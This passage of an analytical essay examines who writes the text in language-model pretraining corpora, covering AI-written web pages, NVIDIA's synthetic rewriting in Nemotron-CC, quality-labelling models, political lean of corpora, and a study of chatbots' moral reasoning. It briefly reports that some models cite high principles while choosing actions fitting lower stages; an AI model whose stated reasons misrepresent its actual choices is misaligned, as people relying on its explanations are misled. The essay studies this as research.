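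Graphite found that the share of new articles written by AI has stayed near 50% since early 2025. AI's share of the whole crawl can still keep rising. Suppose an archive has 1,000 pages written by people and gains 200 pages a year, half of them written by chatbots. The chatbots' share will be 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three. The rise slows in this example, but Visokay and colleagues found that the actual rise sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. Perhaps AI's share has levelled off among new articles but not among other new pages, such as small companies' sales pages.

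### Which human writers chatbots replace

AI writing is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group. The share is 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses, which American universities and government bodies use. They also cite an audit of American newspapers from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9% of articles, mostly from small local outlets.

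Chatbots seem to be replacing copywriters and bloggers faster than they are replacing academics and officials. This could raise graduates' share of the human-written text, even as humans write a smaller share of the whole crawl.

The new text may also differ in content. Dolezal and colleagues used one program to measure how similar pages are in meaning and another to rate their tone. Pages with AI writing were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. When people checked a sample of factual claims, the researchers found no significant rise in errors as AI text became more common. A web that is more uniform and more positive in tone would be a poor source of moral disagreement even if it were accurate, a problem one would expect on the narrow-group view.

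Most existing corpora contain much less chatbot text than the newest crawls. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 2% of pages contained AI writing in early 2023 and 11% in January 2025. Nemotron-CC combines snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so its average should be lower still, not counting any deliberate rewriting.

Quality filters could push the figure up. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste et al., 2026) warns that language models used to judge text tend to score it higher when it resembles their own. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters were both trained partly on language models' output, so either might score chatbot pages above human ones on the same subject, though this would need testing.

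### How NVIDIA rewrote part of the web

Developers rewrite web pages because strict filters leave them short of text, and models gain little from training on the same page many times. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest efforts to do this.

1. They extracted the text from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, kept the English pages and removed duplicates. This left about 4.4 trillion tokens.
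2. Three classifiers scored every page, and the highest of the three scores counted. Two had learned to imitate language models' ratings of educational value, and the third was the DCLM filter.
3. They sorted the pages into 20 groups by score and trained a model on some text from each. They then merged the groups into five quality tiers according to how well those models did on standard tests.
4. They cut pages from the top and bottom tiers into short passages, because the rewriting model oversimplified longer ones. The limit was between 512 and 2,000 tokens, including the instructions.
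5. Mistral NeMo, a fairly small chatbot model, rewrote the passages from the bottom tier in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter.
6. The same model produced five versions of the passages from the top tier: a Wikipedia-style text, a set of questions and answers, a shorter summary, a passage containing only the "knowledge" in the original, and a list of key facts.
7. They deleted unfinished or very short results and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". They attached the questions and answers to the end of the original passage.

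They left the three middle tiers alone to save time and computing power. The next table combines their token counts to show how rewriting changes the balance between tiers.

| Quality tier | Original tokens (billions) | Rewritten tokens (billions) | Share of originals | Share of finished corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 553 | 1,537 | 13% | 33% |
| Three middle tiers | 3,421 | 0 | 78% | 55% |
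| Bottom | 402 | 336 | 9% | 12% |
| Total | 4,376 | 1,873 | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting thus has a similar effect to repetition. Top-tier pages supplied an eighth of the original text, but together with their rewritten versions they make up a third of the corpus. The total for rewritten text may include some human prose, since the questions and answers are attached to original passages.

A high score doesn't guarantee careful writing, though. Idahl and colleagues used a language model to label 10,000 documents from each tier. Higher tiers were better on average, but even the top tier contained some heavy marketing and some pages with very little information. The pipeline would have produced up to five new versions of these pages too.

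The practice has spread since 2024. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that models trained on its own synthetic text scored two to three points higher on average than models trained on Nemotron's. Soofi S relies heavily on machine-processed text, but the main Olmo 3 mix does not.

### Textbooks without an author

A rewritten page usually has one human source, but *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Chinese company Tencent that combines many. A language model writes search queries for each of about 15,400 academic subjects. A search program finds matching passages in a pretraining corpus, and another program groups them by topic. The model then plans a table of contents for a particular audience, such as high school students or researchers, and a second model writes each section from about ten pieces of source text.

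The method produced 686,000 textbooks totaling 32 billion tokens. About a third of the subjects are in the humanities and social sciences, so some of the books probably discuss moral questions. For one subject, a type of neural network, the method turned 1,346 documents into 45 different books.

Tao and colleagues then trained two copies of a model on 200 billion tokens each. Books made up 8% of each copy's text, but one copy got ordinary books and the other got the synthetic textbooks. The copy trained on synthetic textbooks scored about one point higher on average across 28 tests. Developers who want higher scores therefore have a reason to replace human books with synthetic ones, which would remove some of the best evidence for the educated-writer view.

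Such a textbook has no obvious author. People wrote the source passages, but none of them chose the order of the chapters or decided which claims belonged together. A book "for researchers" can sound like a professor's work even if no professor wrote any of its sources.

### Whether an author's judgments survive

Su and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve facts and details such as numbers. That instruction doesn't clearly cover moral judgments. For example, a nurse might write a 1,500-word blog post arguing that a hospital was wrong to hide a dosing error from a patient's family. She might consider the objection that the truth would only have upset them, and explain why she rejects it.

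A list of key facts would probably include the drug, the dose and the date. The question-and-answer version is supposed to cover factual information, so it might include a question about when the error happened but not about whether the hospital acted wrongly. A Wikipedia-style version could include the statement that "the decision drew criticism", which keeps the disagreement but drops the nurse's verdict. The post would also be too long for a single passage, so the model might rewrite the objection without her reply in its input. The summary is the most likely to keep her reasoning, but summaries make up only 8% of the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC.

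The rewriting model, Mistral NeMo, determines what counts as essential, as well as the words and tone. Because it had already been tuned to follow instructions, some of its output's content and style may reflect the people who tuned it more than the people who wrote its training text.

Su and colleagues evaluated their corpus, Nemotron-CC, using test scores, which are poor evidence about judgments. A model trained on the best part of the corpus, nearly half of it synthetic, scored 5.6 points higher than one trained on the DCLM corpus on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only one point higher on a test of reasoning about social situations. This pattern would be expected if rewriting passes on facts better than social understanding, but the two corpora also contain different human-written pages.

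A better experiment would start with editorials and personal essays that take a clear moral position. Readers would see only the rewritten versions and say what the author concluded and why. Researchers would then compare their answers with the originals.

### Educated prose or educated authors

Rewriting may make text look as if an educated person wrote it, even when none did. The clearest case is the bottom tier of Nemotron-CC, where a careless post can come out in the style of an encyclopedia. An auditor who counted genres afterwards might well classify that post as a knowledge article. A.X K1's oversized encyclopedia category is probably an example.

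On the opposite reading, rewriting preserves and concentrates the writing of educated people. About 82% of the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC comes from the top tier, where educated authors are probably more common. The rewriting model also learned its formal style from people, many of them presumably graduates.

Graduates' share depends heavily on which of these readings we choose. Suppose graduates wrote 39.4% of the original text in Nemotron-CC and 56.4% of its top tier. These are the earlier estimates for the unfiltered web and the FineWeb-Edu filter, before counting company pages or tutorials. Graduates' share of the finished corpus is then about 43% if we credit rewritten text to its original authors, and about 28% if we credit it to nobody.

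Either rule is defensible for a claim about schooling. For the moral argument, crediting the original authors makes sense only if the rewritten text keeps their judgments, and the instructions in Nemotron-CC were designed to preserve information. Crediting the original authors is therefore more convincing for text about chemistry than for text about ethics.

Both readings strengthen the narrow-group view. Millions of people wrote the original pages, but one model produced the wording of nearly all the rewritten text, so any bias in what it treats as important could affect well over a trillion tokens.

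## Whether the writing is careful and reasoned

A corpus written mostly by graduates could still contain little careful thought, because people with degrees don't always weigh reasons when they write. The largest measurements of care come from language models trained to grade documents. By one such count, 2.4% of the documents in a huge collection of German web pages earned a grade of excellent, compared with 21.4% in a collection of German PDFs. But a document can get a high grade for polish or clear teaching, which matter less to the moral argument than an honest weighing of reasons.

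### How propella-1 grades a document

Idahl and colleagues think a single quality score hides too much about a document. A closely reasoned legal analysis can be poor teaching material, for example, and a page that teaches well may also be promotional. They therefore built propella-1, a family of three small language models that label documents on 18 properties. To train the models, the researchers wrote a grading manual of about 8,000 words and had several leading language models apply it to sample documents. They then used the largest of the three to label about three billion documents from well-known corpora.

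Four of the properties bear on care. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

| Property | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality | Unacceptable: incoherent text or spam | Excellent: polished, error-free writing with clear insights |
| Reasoning | None: lists, simple stories and pure description | Analytical: arguments in several steps that consider different perspectives or factors and draw conclusions from evidence |
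| Educational value | None: entertainment, transactions or legal boilerplate | High: deliberate teaching that builds from basic to advanced |
| Commercial bias | None: objective information | Pure marketing: sales pages and advertisements |

The top level for reasoning comes closest to what the moral argument needs. However, the manual also allows a document to qualify for the level below it, "explanatory", if it has at least five expressions such as "because", "therefore" or "we conclude" per thousand tokens, which a conspiracy theory could have too.

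Educational value is a worse guide to whether writing is careful and reasoned. Under the manual, opinion pieces get one of the two lowest grades unless they include practical instruction. A newspaper column that fairly weighed the arguments about assisted dying would therefore rank below a good how-to guide.

Idahl and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 documents by comparing their labels with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model. The best small model scored 0.779 on a combined scale where 1 is perfect agreement. No people checked the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that all the models may make the same errors. If they all mistake fluent prose for sound reasoning, for instance, comparing their labels can't reveal the mistake.

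### German web pages and PDFs

The clearest results come from comparing German sources with each other, which avoids differences between languages. FineWeb-2 contains text from web pages, and FinePDFs contains text from PDF files. The last two rows of the table show the percentages multiplied by the size of each collection.

| | FineWeb-2 | FinePDFs |
|---|---|---|
| German documents | 496 million | 36 million |
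| Excellent quality | 2.4% | 21.4% |
| High educational value | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Number of excellent documents | 11.9 million | 7.7 million |
| Number with high educational value | 3.0 million | 2.7 million |

Analytical reasoning is also about 12 times as common in the PDFs. This fits the idea that careful writing is concentrated in reports, papers and other documents that people prepare for work.

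But FineWeb-2 is almost 14 times as large, so it still has more excellent documents than FinePDFs and roughly as many analytical ones. FinePDFs would probably compare better if we counted tokens instead of documents, because PDFs tend to be longer.

The 2.4% figure makes the web look worse than it is. The manual lists quality journalism and well-written blog posts as examples of "good" writing, one level below excellent, so most decent newspaper articles fall outside the 2.4%. The gap in analytical reasoning is harder to dismiss, and it supports the ordinary-web view over the educated-writer view, at least for crawled pages.

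German pages may not be unusual in this respect. Idahl and colleagues compared FineWeb-2 in six European languages, not including English, and found that commercial bias and information density varied most, while reasoning and educational value were more uniform.

Selecting pages by a quality score doesn't remove all the marketing either. The top tier of Nemotron-CC still contains some, along with incomplete documents. None of the three filters used to build the corpus was designed to detect a sales motive. A mattress company's buying guide could explain types of foam clearly enough to pass a filter for educational value, then recommend only the company's own mattresses.

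### Labels for reasoning depth and correctness

Essential AI used a similar method on the English web. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes labels for the depth of a page's reasoning, its correctness and how much education a reader needs to understand it. A page where a professor explains a hard moral question in plain words could therefore get the lowest education label, "general audience".

The reasoning scale runs from facts without reasoning, through "some logical steps that connect ideas", to original insights and proofs. The company checked the labels by comparing its small labelling program with two commercial models, using a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On random pages, the program scored 0.87 for reasoning depth but 0.72 for correctness. Correctness is probably harder to label because spotting a mistake may require knowledge of the subject.

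Most web pages seem to fall into one or two levels of the reasoning scale. The company calculated that labellers who guessed at random, using each label as often as it really occurs, would agree on 89% of pages. Chance agreement rises when most pages share the same few labels, though the figure is also high partly because labellers could give a page two labels and needed only one match.

Essential AI found about 116 million pages that were at least partly about mathematics, but only 19.8 million passed a filter that required some reasoning, a high level of correctness and a suitable kind of page. The filter also excluded research papers and pages where mathematics was only the second subject, so some pages failed for reasons other than poor reasoning or errors. Moral writing probably wouldn't do much better, because a bad moral argument is harder to spot than a wrong sum.

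The company also asked six people to label 1,150 pages by subject, genre, reasoning depth and education level. Agreement on the same pages averaged 0.46 between two people, 0.64 between a person and one of two language models, and 0.81 between the two models. Essential AI treats this as support for using models as the reference.

That is reasonable if people mostly make random slips, because a consistent labeller will then match each person better than two people match each other. But the models could also be consistently wrong in the same way. The averages combine all four kinds of label, so they don't show how much people disagreed about reasoning alone.

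A more useful question is how well reasoned the pages about ethics are. Every page in the corpus has a subject number from a system compatible with the Dewey Decimal Classification, the library system in which 170 stands for ethics. A researcher could use these numbers to select the ethics pages, use the labels to count how many have each level of reasoning, and ask people to read a sample.

### A sales page and a forum post

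Suppose a pharmacology graduate writes a page for a company that sells vitamins. The page correctly explains how the body absorbs vitamin D and cites three studies that found a benefit, but leaves out two that found none. The writer's education is obvious from the prose, but the writer doesn't really weigh the evidence, because the company decided on the conclusion before the writing started.

A forum post can have the opposite combination. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) studied "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In one post, a woman's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception. The woman refused because she thought her sister needed to face her fears.

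The most popular reply calls this "dangerously stupid" and includes a crude insult. It also argues that you can set someone this kind of challenge when they want a coffee, but not when a mistake could change their life. Almost any filter for polished prose would rate the reply poorly, even though it makes an argument about proportion.

OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a much more polite answer to the same post. It blamed neither sister, concluded that there was no clear right or wrong, and didn't mention the risk of pregnancy. People can disagree about the verdict, but only the rude reply deals with what was at stake.

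One good reply doesn't show that the forum is a reliable source of careful judgment. Readers vote for replies they like, and may reward a funny insult or a popular opinion as readily as a well-reasoned one. The schooling of the person who wrote this reply is also unknown.

### Where moral discussion appears

Advice forums contain an unusual amount of explicit moral judgment. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected posts from less than six months of one such forum. After removing the least popular posts and the comments without a verdict, they had 10,826 dilemmas and 476,183 comments, or about 44 per dilemma. They also used an earlier team's labels, which cover more than 300,000 posts and six themes: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations in relationships and social norms.

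No count covers all the moral discussion in a corpus, so the next table gives the nearest categories in WebOrganizer's sample of the crawled web. The rows overlap, because a comment thread can be about religion, and every row includes a lot of text without moral judgments.

| Where moral discussion might appear | Nearest category | Percentage of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Advice forums and arguments between strangers | Comment sections | 8.3 |
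| Opinion pieces, essays and memoirs | Nonfiction writing | 6.6 |
| Questions about family and friends | Social life | 4.8 |
| Sermons and religious teaching | Religion | 4.8 |
| Moral philosophy | Literature, which includes philosophy | 4.9 |

Opinion columns, sermons and philosophy test moral claims in different ways. A columnist may answer the other side's best argument or only its weakest. A preacher can reason carefully from scripture without asking whether the scripture is right. Philosophers are more likely to question their starting points, but they supply very little text, even in collections with millions of research papers.

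This balance depends on which filter a developer chooses. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours essays over comment threads, while the DCLM filter raises the share of both.

### Political text in four corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political opinion more directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They took random samples of English documents from four corpora, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

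| Corpus | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main stage | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, second stage | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents take a side. The true figure is probably higher, because the classifier missed 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning articles in a test on news, and it counts centrist opinion as neutral.

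Many of these documents are about moral questions. Left-leaning text often deals with the rights of minorities, gender equality and affordable housing, and right-leaning text with Christianity, gun laws and abortion law. But the classifier labels only a document's political leaning, so it doesn't distinguish a slogan from a careful essay.

The leftward lean fits the narrow-group view, since it suggests that people who write about politics online aren't a cross-section of the public. It is less clear that educated writers cause it. If they did, one might expect corpora filtered more heavily for educational prose to lean further left, but the two Olmo 3 corpora were filtered more heavily than the other two and lean less. Four corpora are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in many other ways.

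### How chatbots explain their moral choices

A defender of the educated-writer view could point to what models write instead of these audits. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including whether to steal a drug to save a dying spouse and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They graded more than 600 answers on a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who believed moral reasoning develops in six stages. The human figures are rough norms from earlier research.

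| Stage | Typical reason for a choice | Models' answers | Human adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Avoiding punishment or serving one's own interests | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | Meeting other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Following laws and social rules | 10% | 50% |
| 5–6 | Applying abstract principles, such as rights or human dignity | 86% | 20% |

If reflective writers shaped the models, we would expect answers like these. Kasat and colleagues found that the models' choices usually matched their reasons, but a few models repeatedly cited high principles and then chose an action that fitted a lower stage. The mismatch was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-80B.

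The style of reasoning also hardly changed between dilemmas. The average stage was 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food and 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. People's reasoning tends to vary more, depending on the stakes and how familiar the situation is.

Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the thinking that normally goes with it. The choice of dilemmas may also contribute, because philosophers and psychologists have discussed several of them for decades, and a model may have learned about them mainly from textbooks and essays. It might write differently about an everyday dispute, such as a quarrel over a wedding invitation.

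The grading also has weaknesses. Language models graded the answers, and they may give high marks for impressive vocabulary that the study is meant to discount. Kohlberg's theory is also controversial among psychologists, partly because it ranks appeals to abstract principle above other kinds of moral thought.

### Why tuning hides the authors' influence

Developers had tuned all 13 models by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. People who rate answers may prefer ones that mention dignity, rights and harm. A model could then write like a moral philosopher even if its pretraining corpus contained little philosophy. Either the people who wrote the corpus or the people who tuned the model could have produced the 86%, so the figure is weak evidence about both groups.

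Kasat and colleagues favour tuning as the explanation. As a partial check, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned mainly for programming, which used fewer moral terms. Yet its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size. Less moral tuning apparently reduced the moral vocabulary without lowering the stage, which fits poorly with the idea that tuning alone produces the principled style.

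Other research suggests that models may learn some moral concepts from ordinary text during pretraining, without anyone teaching them explicitly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a study in which researchers identified moral categories from a model's internal activity with a simple calculation.

Ceron and colleagues tested whether pretraining influences models' political opinions. They asked models about 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, then compared the answers with the positions in the training text on eight policy issues. Before any tuning, Olmo 3's positions had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main corpus, so the model already had much the same leanings as the corpus. Tuning could strengthen those leanings, since the first set of tuning examples had about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

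This correlation doesn't show that the text caused the opinions. It covers only eight issues, and the positions in the four corpora are so similar that Olmo 3's opinions would probably match any of them almost as well as they match its own. A better test would use corpora whose positions differ.

### A test on untuned models

A similar test for moral reasoning could compare the untuned and tuned versions of a model whose training corpus is public, such as Olmo 3. Untuned models are bad at following instructions, so researchers would do better to give them the start of a text to continue.

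1. Write several openings about the same dilemma, such as the first lines of a philosophy essay, a newspaper column, a sermon and a reply on an advice forum.
2. Have both versions of the model continue each opening many times.
3. Ask people who don't know which version wrote a text to record the choice it defends, its reasons and whether it answers an objection.
4. Repeat the test with everyday conflicts that aren't in textbooks.

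If the untuned model appealed to principles in nearly every continuation, including the forum replies, the chatbots' style would probably come from pretraining. If about half of its continuations appealed to laws and social rules, as human adults tend to, tuning would be the more likely source. The untuned model might instead reason like a philosopher in the essay and like an angry stranger in the forum reply. In that case, pretraining would have taught it many styles of moral reasoning, and tuning would have made one of them the default.

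The third result seems most likely, given the range of writing in these corpora. It would weaken the moral argument even if graduates wrote most of the text, because careful writing would be one style among many and developers would decide how often users see it.

Researchers still need to test whether careful writing improves a model's moral reasoning. They could train two small models on corpora with the same topics and number of tokens, but include more text that answers objections in one corpus. If the model trained on that corpus answered objections more often when writing about new dilemmas, the careful writing would be the likely cause, regardless of how much schooling the writers had.
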